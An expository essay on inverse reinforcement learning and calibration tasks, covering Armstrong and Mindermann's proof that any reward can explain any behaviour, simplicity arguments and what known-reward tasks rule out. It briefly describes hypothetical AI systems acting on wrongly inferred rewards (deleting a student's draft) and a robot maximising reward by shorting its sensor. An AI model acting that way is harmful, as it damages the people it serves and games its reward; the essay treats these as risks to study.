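# Calibration tasks and the problem of telling a person's goals from their mistakes

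## Goals, planners and calibration tasks

In research on how machines can learn what people want, a calibration task is one in which an observer already knows the person's goal. The observer can therefore see what kinds of mistakes the person makes in pursuing it, such as being overconfident or having a poor sense of time. This knowledge can then help the observer infer what the person wants in other tasks, where the goal is unknown.

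The idea belongs to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function scores states and actions by how much the person wants them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down the reward and the machine learns by trial and error how to earn a lot of it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this suits chess well because the reward is plain: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Nobody has a comparable formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. IRL therefore starts from people who can already do the task and looks for the reward that would explain their actions. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate which routes travellers prefer, and recommendations based on the estimate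 improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Most drivers are fairly good at getting where they want to go. People's goals are harder to infer when they are bad at getting what they want.

### The late paper

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects the work to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline anyway. An observer who sees all of the student's behaviour but none of the student's thoughts has to infer what the student wanted.

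Three explanations fit the same timeline. The student may have wanted to submit on time but misjudged the work. Or the student may have judged the work correctly, oddly enjoyed long nights of writing, and not cared about the deadline. Shah and colleagues raise a stranger possibility, that the student overestimated the time required and had hoped to finish even later.

Nearly everyone will choose the first, and good evidence supports that choice. The planning fallacy is psychologists' name for the tendency to expect one's own project to run to plan while knowing that similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked them to predict their submission date as accurately as they could. The average prediction was 33.9 days and the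 average thesis took 55.5, leaving out four students who had not finished when the records stopped two semesters later. Only 29.7 per cent finished within their own best estimate. The students were also asked how long they would take if everything went as poorly as possible. Their average answer was 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished within their own worst-case estimate.

The predictions were informative, since students who expected to take longer tended to take longer (the correlation was 0.77). But most students erred in the same direction, so averaging over many of them does not cancel the error.

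An observer who uses this finding to interpret the late paper is using information from outside the student's behaviour. That behaviour alone does not show which account is right, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that observing more of it would not help without some further assumption.

### Worlds, policies and planners

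Stating the problem exactly means separating three things that everyday talk runs together.

The first is the world the person acts in, formally a Markov decision process without a reward function (MDP/R). It consists of a set of states, a set of available actions, a starting state and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state given the present state and the person's action. ("Markov" means that earlier history doesn't change those probabilities once the present state and action are known.) In an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans use the example of driving, where the states are the car's possible positions and orientations, the actions are the control signals, and the transition rule is the way the car responds. In the student's world, a state might be the number of days left and pages written, the actions might be working and resting,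 and the transition rule would give how many pages a day of work is likely to yield. Only the reward function, which the MDP/R leaves out, would make pages better than rest.

The second is the policy, the rule for what the person does in each state, or for how likely each action is if the person is not consistent. "With twenty days left and nothing written, rest" would be one line of a policy. An observer who watches for long enough can in principle learn the whole policy, so theorists often assume the observer knows it perfectly and study what the observer still cannot learn.

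What remains hidden is the reward and the third thing, the planner: the function that turns a reward and a world into behaviour. Shah and colleagues write it as

π = D(w, r),

where w is the world, r the reward, D the planner and π the resulting policy. Armstrong and Mindermann hold the world fixed and write p(R) = π for the same relation. All of the person's biases and errors go into the planner. That includes false beliefs: the transition rule records how long writing really takes, so the student's mistaken two weeks has to sit in the planner. Rohin Shah, explaining the formalism to the podcast host Daniel Filan, put the phrase "planning module" in scare quotes, and it is safest to treat the planner as bookkeeping. The method does not need a separate organ of planning in the brain. Some authors use another name for much the same object. A forum summary of *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement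 Learning* calls any function from rewards to policies a behavioural model, and folds the transition rule into it.

A decomposition is a planner and a reward that together produce the observed policy. Several decompositions fit the student who starts a paper a month early and still misses the deadline. The student may want to submit on time but have a planner that underestimates writing time, or may have an accurate planner and unusual preferences that lead to the same behavior. An observer who wants to infer the student's reward has to pick a decomposition, even if the observer never mentions the planner.

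### What IRL usually assumes

Most IRL algorithms fix the planner in advance. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists the most common options as optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation, which is closely related to Boltzmann rationality.

An optimal person always takes the action with the highest value, which is the reward the action brings now plus the reward the person can expect later by continuing to act optimally. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less. An algorithm that assumes optimality can't treat any action as a mistake. If the student prefers working today but rests once by accident, the algorithm has to find a reward under which resting was at least as good as working.

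The Boltzmann-rational person is allowed to slip. Such a person chooses each option with a probability that grows with its value:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · value(a)).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": compute the exponential for every option, then divide each by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, whatever the person wants, and the behaviour carries no information about the reward. As β grows, the probability gathers on the best option, and in the limit the person is optimal. (Rawat and Rust use the letter β for something else, the rate at which a person discounts the future.)

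On a day when working has value 2 for the student and resting has value 1, the student works with probability 50 per cent if β = 0, about 73 per cent if β = 1, and above 99 per cent if β = 5. The probability depends only on β and the gap between the two values, so the formula predicts that people often make mistakes that lose little value and rarely make mistakes that lose a lot. This prediction is a large part of the formula's appeal.

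Economists reached the same formula from a different assumption, and the difference affects how to tell wants from errors. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always chooses the best option, and the choice looks random only because the observer cannot see everything that affects it. Bayesian IRL, an early method that assigns probabilities to candidate rewards, treats the randomness as failure to optimise. So on the 27 per cent of days when the student with β = 1 rests, an economist may suppose the student had a good reason that the observer cannot see, such as a headache or a visiting friend, while a computer scientist sees a mistake. Both interpretations give the same probabilities for a single choice like this one.

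The formula is also used outside route planning, in training language models. Developers commonly show people two answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward to the replies, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe the standard version, in which the probability that a rater prefers the first answer follows the Boltzmann formula for two options, with the same fixed β for every rater and comparison.

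The Boltzmann formula does not model learning, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes. It captures an inability to optimise the true reward, but a student who gets better at judging time over the years needs some further model. More seriously, the formula cannot represent systematic error, because it never makes the best option less likely than any other. If someone picks the worse of two options nine times out of ten, no value of β will reproduce that behaviour from the person's true reward. Shah told Filan that the model has to treat the choice as a coin that comes up tails every time the person is in that situation. Within the model, it is easier to explain the behaviour by concluding that the person likes the worse option.

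### Acting on the wrong reward

Steinhardt and Evans give a numerical version of the late paper example. Alice has nine days to write a tedious paper. Each day she either works, which has a utility of -1, or waits, which has a utility of 0. When she finishes, she gets a reward of unknown size, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. A fully rational Alice would do the work on the first day or never, but the Alice in their example waits until the last possible day, as people often do.

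After six days of data on Alice's waiting, an algorithm that assumed optimal choice plus Boltzmann noise assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she finally finished it, the estimate returned to roughly its initial value, because the algorithm now attributed the whole episode to heavy noise. A second algorithm allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people weight the near future so heavily that they abandon earlier plans for immediate temptations. It never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper.

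The mistaken estimate might do little harm if it were used only to forecast Alice's next move. But an assistant that used it to act for her would, on the sixth day, have good reason to help her drop the paper. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that infers that the graduate student enjoys working long nights for their own sake, and so deletes the draft to provide the "joy" of writing it again. Steinhardt and Evans give smaller examples. When someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes full knowledge concludes that the person wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting passwords seems to want to reset them. A machine that acted on these inferences would help people repeat their mistakes. Horter and colleagues see the same risk in language models, which can reproduce or even amplify the biases of the people who rated their answers.

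Regret is the standard measure of the harm done by acting on a wrongly inferred reward. It is the value lost, according to the person's true reward, by following a given policy instead of the best one. Accurate prediction does not guarantee low regret. An algorithm may correctly predict what Alice does every day and still choose actions that are bad for her when it acts on the reward it inferred.

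One could avoid this problem by giving up on rewards and training the machine to copy the person, but the machine would then copy the person's mistakes too, such as handing the paper in late. Armstrong and Mindermann list situations in which a reward is worth having, including when the machine must outperform the person or work in a new environment. Copied mistakes are a serious drawback in both.

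### The calibration proposal

The late paper is hard to interpret because the observer must infer both the planner and the reward from one policy. Calibration provides one of them first. It has four steps, and the sections below follow the same order.

1. **Set a known reward.** The observer gives the person a task with a stated goal, or finds one where the goal seems obvious. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, present the person with a reward function and ask for feedback, such as demonstrations or comparisons, with respect to it. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis servers that takes the reward as given: 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise.
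2. **Fit the planner.** The observer searches for the planner that, given this world and this reward, best reproduces what the person did. Ghosal and colleagues fit a single number, β. Shah and colleagues train a neural network to stand in for the entire planner.
3. **Carry the planner to a target task**, meaning a task in which the reward is unknown. This step relies on the fixed-planner assumption, that the planner at work in the calibration tasks is also at work in the target task.
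4. **Solve for the reward.** The observer holds the planner still and searches for the reward that, passed through it, yields the behaviour seen in the target task.

In the calibration task, the observer knows the world w₁, the reward r₁ and the policy π₁, and looks for a planner D with D(w₁, r₁) = π₁. In the target task, the observer knows w₂ and π₂, and then looks for a reward r₂ with D(w₂, r₂) = π₂.

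Over a term, a supervisor might offer the student a prize for each of several short writing jobs, given only if the job is in by a set date, and assume that the student wants the prizes. The student allows less than half the time each job needs and keeps missing out. The supervisor concludes that the student plans as though writing took less than half as long as it does. The student then begins the paper a month before the deadline and finishes it late. A student with the same planner who enjoyed last-minute nights would have expected two weeks of work and begun about two weeks before the deadline. This student began a month before, as someone with that planner would if they wanted to finish on time with two weeks to spare.

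## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

The supervisor who offered prizes for short writing jobs already believed that the student wanted the prizes, and could not have learned this from the student's behaviour alone. Without a belief of this kind, an observer cannot tell whether the student wanted to finish the paper. In a 2018 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward can explain any behaviour, and argue that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, does not help.

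### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Theorem 1 in Armstrong and Mindermann is that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p that turns R into π, written p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward. Then p outputs π for the reward R.

Excluding planners that ignore the reward changes little, even though someone who would behave the same way whatever they wanted would be very odd. For any reward R, there is a planner that outputs π for R and acts optimally for every other reward. This planner responds to what the person wants in almost every case, yet it still leaves R as a possible explanation of π.

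The second half of the theorem is about planners. If a planner can produce π, then by definition some reward makes it do so. Behaviour therefore rules out a few planners but no rewards. For example, a student who has worked even once does not have a planner that always rests.

### One student, five explanations

We can check this by hand in a very small version of the late paper example. The world has two states, early (the deadline is far off) and late (the deadline is close). In each state the student can work or rest. Whatever the student does, the early state leads to the late state, after which the episode ends, so a policy's value is the sum of the rewards earned in the two states. The student rests in the early state and works in the late state.

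Most people would call this procrastination. On this account, the student wants the pages written, so working earns a reward of 1 and resting earns 0 in both states. When the deadline is close, the student's planner picks the action with the higher reward. When the deadline is far off, it picks work only if work beats rest by at least 1.5. Work beats rest by only 1, so the student rests early and works late.

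Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other decompositions directly from the policy:

- The indifferent planner outputs "rest, then work" for every reward, and its partner is a reward of zero for everything. On this account the student wants nothing.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its partner is a reward of 1 for whatever the student in fact does in each state and 0 for anything else. Resting early earns 1 and working late earns 1, so the planner rests and then works. On this account the student never makes a mistake.
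- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its partner gives −1 for whatever the student does and 0 for anything else. On this account the student always does the worst thing available.

These decompositions are degenerate because they fit the behaviour perfectly but give no sensible account of what the student wants. The same method works for anyone else if we replace the student's policy with that person's.

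A fifth explanation comes from reversing the sensible one. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

because the two minus signs cancel. The procrastinator who wants the pages written becomes a student who wants them unwritten, with −1 for working and 0 for resting. This student rests early, which is right by that reward, and then takes the worse action when the deadline is close.

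| Explanation | Early: work / rest | Late: work / rest | Best policy by that reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrastinator who wants the pages | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | work, then work |
| Indifferent planner | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | any |
| Greedy planner | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | rest, then work |
| Anti-greedy planner | 0 / −1 | −1 / 0 | work, then rest |
| Reversed procrastinator | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | rest, then rest |

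All five explanations produce the behaviour the observer saw. This world has only four possible policies, and each is optimal under a different one of the four non-zero rewards. An assistant trying to help the student could not tell which policy to choose.

### Watching for longer

More data would not help the observer choose among the five explanations, because all five predict the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the student's whole policy and how the world works, so the observer can predict everything the student will do.

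Watching the student in other courses doesn't help either. If we make the course part of the state, so that "early in chemistry" and "early in history" are different states, the theorem applies to this larger world too. IRL has other ambiguities, some of which remain even when the planner is known. An observer can resolve many of these by watching an optimal person in enough different worlds, but this doesn't work when the person may be making mistakes of an unknown kind.

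Even a complete description of how someone works may not be enough to separate their goals from their mistakes. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes a simple agent whose entire program the observer knows. The agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a button marked X. It then switches to a second button, and switches back when the outsider presses X again. This program fits three interpretations. The agent may want to press the first button, with X overriding that desire as coercive brain surgery might. It may want to press the second, with X freeing it from a constraint. Or X may change what the agent enjoys, so that it acts rationally throughout.

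Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player whose program would reveal her goal, but only to an observer who already knows what the program's variables mean.

### What a wrong guess can cost

An assistant that cannot identify the reward might still look for a policy that does tolerably well whatever the student wants. A theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) limits how well this can work. The paper is about machines whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. If any corruption is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to people, with behaviour in place of the reward signal and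 the unknown planner in place of the corruption.

The theorem is that whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward gives it at least half the largest regret that any policy could suffer under any reward. The proof pairs each reward with its opposite. Let M be the highest value that any policy can earn under R, m the lowest, and V the value that the assistant's policy earns. Its regret under R is M − V. Under −R every value changes sign, so the best possible value is −m, the assistant earns −V, and its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to

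(M − V) + (V − m) = M − m.

At least one of them must therefore be half of M − m or more. But M − m is also the regret of the worst policy under R. Choosing the R for which this gap is largest completes the proof. (The rewards in Everitt and colleagues lie between 0 and 1, so they pair R with 1 − R, and the argument is otherwise the same.)

In the student's world, with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 4, which occurs when the right action earns 1 and the wrong one −1 in both states and the assistant chooses wrongly in both. An assistant that always chose work could have a regret of 4. If it tossed a fair coin in each state, its expected regret would never exceed 2, half the maximum. Without information about the student's goals, no assistant can guarantee a lower expected regret than that.

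This is a worst case, and most of the rewards it covers are absurd, such as one where the student wants to work only when the deadline is far off. But ruling out absurd rewards helps only if the remaining ones don't conflict too badly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem for smaller sets of rewards. One example has two states and two possible rewards, each for being in a different state. The safest policy alternates between the states and loses half the attainable value whichever reward is correct.

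Everitt and colleagues get positive results only by adding assumptions. They assume, for instance, that the designers have made sure the reward signal is accurate in some safe states, such as when the robot is back in the lab. Calibration tasks rely on a similar assumption about people, that their reward in the task is known.

### Why simplicity does not choose the right explanation

Results like Theorem 1 are common in machine learning, where researchers call them no-free-lunch theorems. They show that no method can do better than the others without assumptions about the problem. Practitioners usually assume that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones, and this works well. The anti-greedy student seems like a contrived explanation that a preference for simplicity should rule out.

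Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has high complexity because the program usually has to list every result.

Take any decomposition (p, R) that fits the student's policy, sensible or not. A program that outputs p and R needs only one more short instruction, "apply p to R", to output the policy π. From π, a few more instructions will build any of the degenerate decompositions. To get the indifferent planner, wrap π in a function that ignores its input, and attach a reward of zero. To get the greedy planner's reward, write a function that checks whether an action is the one π would choose. The greedy planner itself is a short loop that finds the largest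 number in a list. If c is the most that these extra instructions add, then

K(degenerate decomposition) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where K stands for Kolmogorov complexity. Since this holds for every (p, R) that fits, it holds for the simplest one too. No explanation of the student's behaviour can be much simpler than the degenerate ones.

The reversed explanation is even easier to construct, because two minus signs turn (p, R) into (−p, −R). Two more turn it back, so the complexities of the two explanations differ by at most c. If the explanation in which the student wants to finish is simple, the one in which the student wants not to finish is simple too.

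How small c is depends on the programming language, so the theorem requires the language to be c-reasonable, meaning that it can make all these conversions without adding more than c to the length of the shortest program. A language could fail this condition badly if, for example, the single character "0" stood for the sensible decomposition and every other decomposition took a billion characters. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a preference for simplicity would lead to the right answer in such a language. But the designer would have needed to know that answer already. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open question.

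A harder objection is that c might be large even in an ordinary language. One reviewer, in a report published by NeurIPS (2018), pointed out that the number of decompositions as simple as the degenerate ones grows exponentially with c, and asked for an upper bound on c. The size of c matters because the usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit in its program. If the two minus signs added twenty bits, the reversed explanation would be about a million times less likely than the original.

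I think the better reply is that the choice of sign convention can affect which explanation is shorter. Many engineers write programs that minimise costs instead of maximising rewards. In a language designed for them, the basic planner would minimise, and the reversed explanation could be the shorter one. The twenty bits would then reflect a convention among programmers and give no information about the student.

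### What remains a conjecture

The argument so far does not show how complex the sensible decomposition is. The degenerate decompositions have close to the minimum complexity, but the sensible one might too, in which case a preference for simplicity would not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann believe the sensible decomposition is substantially more complex, but they state this as a conjecture (Conjecture 9) and argue for it informally. They could hardly prove it, because a proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and anyone who had that definition would have solved most of the problem.

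Their main argument is that a sensible decomposition contains a lot of detail about bias. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods. This is an example of anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull a judgement towards it. A sensible planner would need to include the size of the effect for each person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate decompositions contain no such detail. With the indifferent or the greedy planner, the student never loses any value, and with the anti-greedy planner, the student loses the same amount at every step.

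Armstrong later argued more briefly, in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than the person's full policy. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, considers someone bidding for chocolate who prefers either milk or dark. The auction's rules make it best to bid what the chocolate is worth to the bidder, but the bidder may also have a bias strong enough to reverse the bids. A higher bid for milk chocolate then fits both an unbiased person who prefers milk and a biased person who prefers dark. Four combinations of preference and bias produce only two patterns of bidding, so the bids can't reveal which combination the bidder has.

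This argument has a gap. An object can contain a lot of detail and still have a short description, like the first million digits of the square root of two. Perhaps people produce their behaviour by combining something like wants with something like a flawed planner. The shortest program for the student's policy might then work by computing the sensible p and R and applying p to R. The degenerate decompositions, which need the policy as an ingredient, would be slightly longer than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs do not rule this out.

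The paper does give evidence against a short rule that leads from behaviour to the sensible decomposition into goals and mistakes. If there were such a rule, we would expect people who see the same behaviour to agree about which parts of it are mistakes, but often they don't. A study found that American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about what it is rational to do in the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one. The NeurIPS reviewer had called the assumption that no short rule exists strong and unjustified, but found the explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

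I find the conjecture plausible, though the long search for a rule is fairly weak evidence that no rule exists. The reversed explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the sensible decomposition were very simple, its opposite would be about as simple.

### Other measures of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on how long a program takes to run, and some degenerate decompositions are slow. With ten actions available, the greedy planner has to run the student's policy ten times to find which action earns the reward. Penalising running time as well as length might therefore exclude this planner.

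In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of this kind, one that adds the running time to the length and one that adds its logarithm. Neither measure rules out the indifferent planner, which ignores the reward and runs the policy once. They also fail to rule out the greedy planner if it can inspect the code of the reward function, because it can then detect that the code is just the policy in a wrapper and run the policy directly. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof of this.

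Penalising only the reward's complexity favours a reward of zero, and penalising only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner. Some people have suggested requiring the reward and the planner to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three degenerate decompositions, but not mixtures of them, such as one that treats a student as indifferent early and greedy late.

In a note on Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to regularisation, the general machine learning term for penalising complicated models. He still takes the argument as a sign that regularisation would not be enough to separate goals from mistakes.

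An older philosophical question is whether preferring simplicity is a sound method in itself or just an assumption that the subject matter is simple. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses this question for machine learning in general. In prediction tasks, a bad assumption tends to cause bad predictions eventually. A wrong decomposition of the student's behaviour into goals and mistakes never causes bad predictions, so the observer gets no such warning.

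### Does it matter in practice?

Shah expects the impossibility result to be a problem in theory but not in practice, since many machine learning systems work despite the field's many no-free-lunch theorems. Another NeurIPS reviewer similarly argued that existing inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods perform well enough without guaranteeing that they recover the true reward.

A commenter on Armstrong's post described picking up a knife in the kitchen that morning and making a sandwich, when using the knife for self-harm was equally possible. The commenter thought this was enough to reject any reward function under which they wanted the injury, and that a modest number of similarly obvious constraints would remove most of the dangerous reward functions.

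Armstrong agreed that any particular wrong reward is easy to reject, but argued that many others are also simpler than the right one. He said that adding constraints until only the right reward was left would in effect mean writing it out by hand. The commenter replied that one constraint can remove many wrong rewards at once. They did not agree, partly because nobody had stated the constraints precisely enough to test.

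A different commenter, in *reward learning summary*, proposed a more definite constraint. It treats a planner as more likely if it would earn a lot of reward on average across randomly chosen goals, on the grounds that evolution favours creatures that are good at getting what they want. This counts against the indifferent planner, which does no better than chance, and heavily against the anti-greedy one. But in the student's world the greedy planner has the highest average reward, so this constraint alone would favour the conclusion that the student meant to rest early and made no mistake.

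Armstrong's general answer, in *bias in rationality is much worse than noise*, is that most sceptical arguments, such as Descartes' demon who deceives us about everything, are harmless and change nobody's plans. He thinks human preferences are different because errors about them matter for AI alignment and a preference for simplicity does not correct them.

A route-planning app can work very well by assuming that drivers want to reach their destinations. But such successes are weak evidence about harder cases, because nobody knows beforehand what the person wants in them.

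### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observing behaviour cannot establish these assumptions. One example is the assumption that people seldom want to miss their own deadlines. Another is the Boltzmann formula, when an observer uses it to decide which of the student's actions were slips.

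In terms of probability, the observer wants to know how likely the policy is, given a reward:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p).

The sum runs over all possible planners, and P(p) is the probability of each planner before the observer has seen any behaviour. The left-hand side is undefined without P(p), and any choice of P(p) is an assumption about how people make mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that conclusions about what ought to be don't follow from facts about what is without a further premise. *The Specification Trap (2025)* makes the same criticism of IRL, arguing that IRL uses a modelling choice to turn descriptive facts about behaviour into instructions for a machine.

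An observer's assumptions can greatly affect what they can infer from behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* compares two assumptions about someone who is still learning a task. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero over time, they can in general infer nothing about the learner's preferences beyond the favourite action in each state. Assuming that the learner is Boltzmann-rational lets the observer estimate the whole reward function, with a limit on the error that depends on how often the learner visits each state.

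People constantly make judgements like this about each other and often agree, as they do about the late paper. Yet Theorem 1 applies to human observers as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions that do not come from observation alone.

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong suggests that these assumptions come from empathy. Evolution has equipped people to understand others by treating them as similar to themselves, so the sensible explanation of someone's behaviour feels simple to us, though it would be complicated for a machine without that ability. He compares this to how "Thor is angry" feels like a simpler explanation of lightning than electromagnetism but is much more complex. In his view, a person's preferences are an interpretation that people are disposed to share, rather than an objective fact about the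 world.

A reader called Veedrac disagreed, comparing preferences to temperature. We can number temperatures so that hotter things get higher numbers or lower ones, and neither scheme is much simpler, but some things are still objectively hotter than others. Veedrac argued that having many mathematical models of a person's preferences likewise doesn't show that the preferences are subjective, because people really do like some things more than others and those feelings are part of the world.

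Veedrac may be right about that. But the feelings are not part of the policy, so an observer who has only the policy would still need another assumption to connect the student's behaviour to what the student likes.

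## What known-reward tasks rule out and what they leave open

Calibration tasks assume that we know the student's reward, which we can't infer from behaviour alone. Suppose for now that this assumption is certainly right, and the student wants only the supervisor's prizes. That rules out some explanations of the student's behaviour but leaves many open.

### Explanations that calibration refutes

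In the small world from the previous section, the student chooses between working and resting in an early state and again in a late state. The supervisor sets two jobs. The first has only a prize, so working earns 1 and resting earns 0 in each state. The second adds a fine for resting, so working still earns 1 but resting earns −1. The student works only in the late state when there is just a prize, but works in both states when there is also a fine.

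Each of the five planners from the previous section makes a prediction about these jobs:

| Planner | Prize only | Prize and fine |
|---|---|---|
| Procrastinating | rest, then work | work, then work |
| Indifferent | rest, then work | rest, then work |
| Greedy | work, then work | work, then work |
| Anti-greedy | rest, then rest | rest, then rest |
| Reversed procrastinating | rest, then rest | rest, then rest |
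| *What the student did* | *rest, then work* | *work, then work* |

Only the procrastinating planner predicts both jobs correctly. Working is worth 1 more than resting with the prize alone and 2 more with the fine, and this planner's threshold for working early is 1.5.

The indifferent planner outputs the same policy for every reward, so it can match any single task. Refuting it takes two known rewards in the same world. A single task refutes the greedy planner if the student passes up the higher immediate reward. If the student had always taken the higher immediate reward, the greedy planner would not have been ruled out, and it might have been the correct description.

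The reversed planner is the most important of these to rule out, because neither a preference for simplicity nor more tasks with unknown rewards could rule it out. In a calibration task, the observer knows the sign of the reward, so a reversed planner makes the wrong prediction whenever the student would behave differently if the prizes were penalties.

### A planner that changes in the target task

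Shah and colleagues say that an algorithm with access to some known rewards does "not obviously fail" under Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. But if the planner can be any function of the world and the reward, the impossibility still holds in the target task. The proof, derived here, is a short extension of Theorem 1.

Suppose the observer has n calibration tasks. In task k, the world is w_k, the known reward is r_k and the student's policy is π_k. The target world w\* is not one of the calibration worlds, and the student's policy there is π\*. Define a planner D as follows:

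- if w = w_k and r = r_k, then D(w, r) = π_k;
- if w = w\*, then D(w, r) = π\*, whatever r is;
- in all other cases, D(w, r) can be anything.

This planner reproduces everything the student did in the calibration tasks. In the target world, D(w\*, R) = π\* for every reward R, so every target reward remains possible. Each additional calibration task would add a line to the definition of D without excluding any target reward.

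For the student, D might procrastinate on short jobs, but rest and then work on a paper regardless of the reward. A student with this planner might want the paper finished, want it unfinished or not care. We could also use the procrastinating planner for short jobs and its reversed version for papers, and conclude that the student wants the paper unwritten. Requiring the planner to respond to rewards in every world would not help much, for the same reason as in the original theorem.

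The result is only slightly better if the target task takes place in one of the calibration worlds. The calibration tasks fix the planner's output in that world for the calibration rewards, but we can still set it to π\* for all other rewards. The observer can exclude only the calibration rewards that led to a different policy in that world. Suppose the student rests and then works on a paper in the same world as the two short jobs. The reward cannot be exactly 1 for working and −1 for resting, because with that reward the student worked in both states. But it could be 1 for working and −0.999 for resting, or −1 for working and 0 for resting.

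Formally, D is a single function that takes the world as an input, so a student who plans one way on short jobs and another way on papers still has a fixed planner, though not in the everyday sense. The fixed-planner assumption therefore constrains nothing until we also restrict what a planner can be. Shah and colleagues assume that people plan in the same way in sufficiently similar environments, but acknowledge that this still lets a planner turn any world and reward into any policy, so they also try to keep the planner simple.

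Banning every planner that changes between situations would go too far. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use such a planner to describe coercion. The planner is fully rational in ordinary states but ignores the person's reward in states where someone has overridden their will, for example with drugs or brain surgery. An observer who banned this planner would have to conclude that the victim's goals had changed.

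### Simplicity after calibration

Calibration makes a preference for simplicity more useful for rejecting reversed explanations. An explanation that reverses the student's planner only on papers needs an extra instruction, such as "if this is a paper, change the sign". It is therefore now longer than the unreversed explanation in any ordinary programming language, whether programmers maximise rewards or minimise costs.

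Simplicity does less against a planner that has the student's target policy written into it. Suppose the observer has found the procrastinating planner p from the calibration tasks and knows the target world. To complete the explanation, the observer can record either the reward R\* that the student pursued in the target or the policy π\* that the student followed. Since applying p to R\* gives π\*,

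K(π\* | p) ≤ K(R\* | p) + c,

where K(x | p) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given p, and c is the length of a few fixed instructions. Recording what the student did therefore never takes much more space than recording what the student wanted, and it may take less. This remains true however many calibration tasks there are.

### Choosing tasks at random

Machine learning usually avoids no-free-lunch results partly by sampling at random. If a student plans differently in one job out of ten, a random sample of thirty jobs will include at least one exception about 96 per cent of the time. A planner that behaves differently in the target task would usually do so in some of the sampled tasks too, where the observer could notice.

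Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) rely on sampling of this kind in *Supervised Reward Inference*. They train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, and it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a separate model of the planner. They prove that, under some technical conditions, its estimates approach the best possible ones as the data grow. For the proof, they assume nothing about the kinds of mistakes people make, but they do assume that the behaviour the network later interprets comes from the same distribution as the behaviour in its training data.

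In a simulation, researchers know the reward in every task, so they can randomly choose which tasks to train on and which to hold back for testing. The supervisor cannot do this, because the calibration tasks have to be short jobs where the supervisor already knows what the student wants, and what the student wants from the paper is unknown. If the student plans differently when nobody is offering a prize, the supervisor will not find that out by observing more jobs with prizes.

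### Restricting the planner

The proof above works because we can choose the planner's output separately in each world. If we require the planner to belong to a family with only a few adjustable numbers, we lose this freedom, and we can learn something about the target from calibration.

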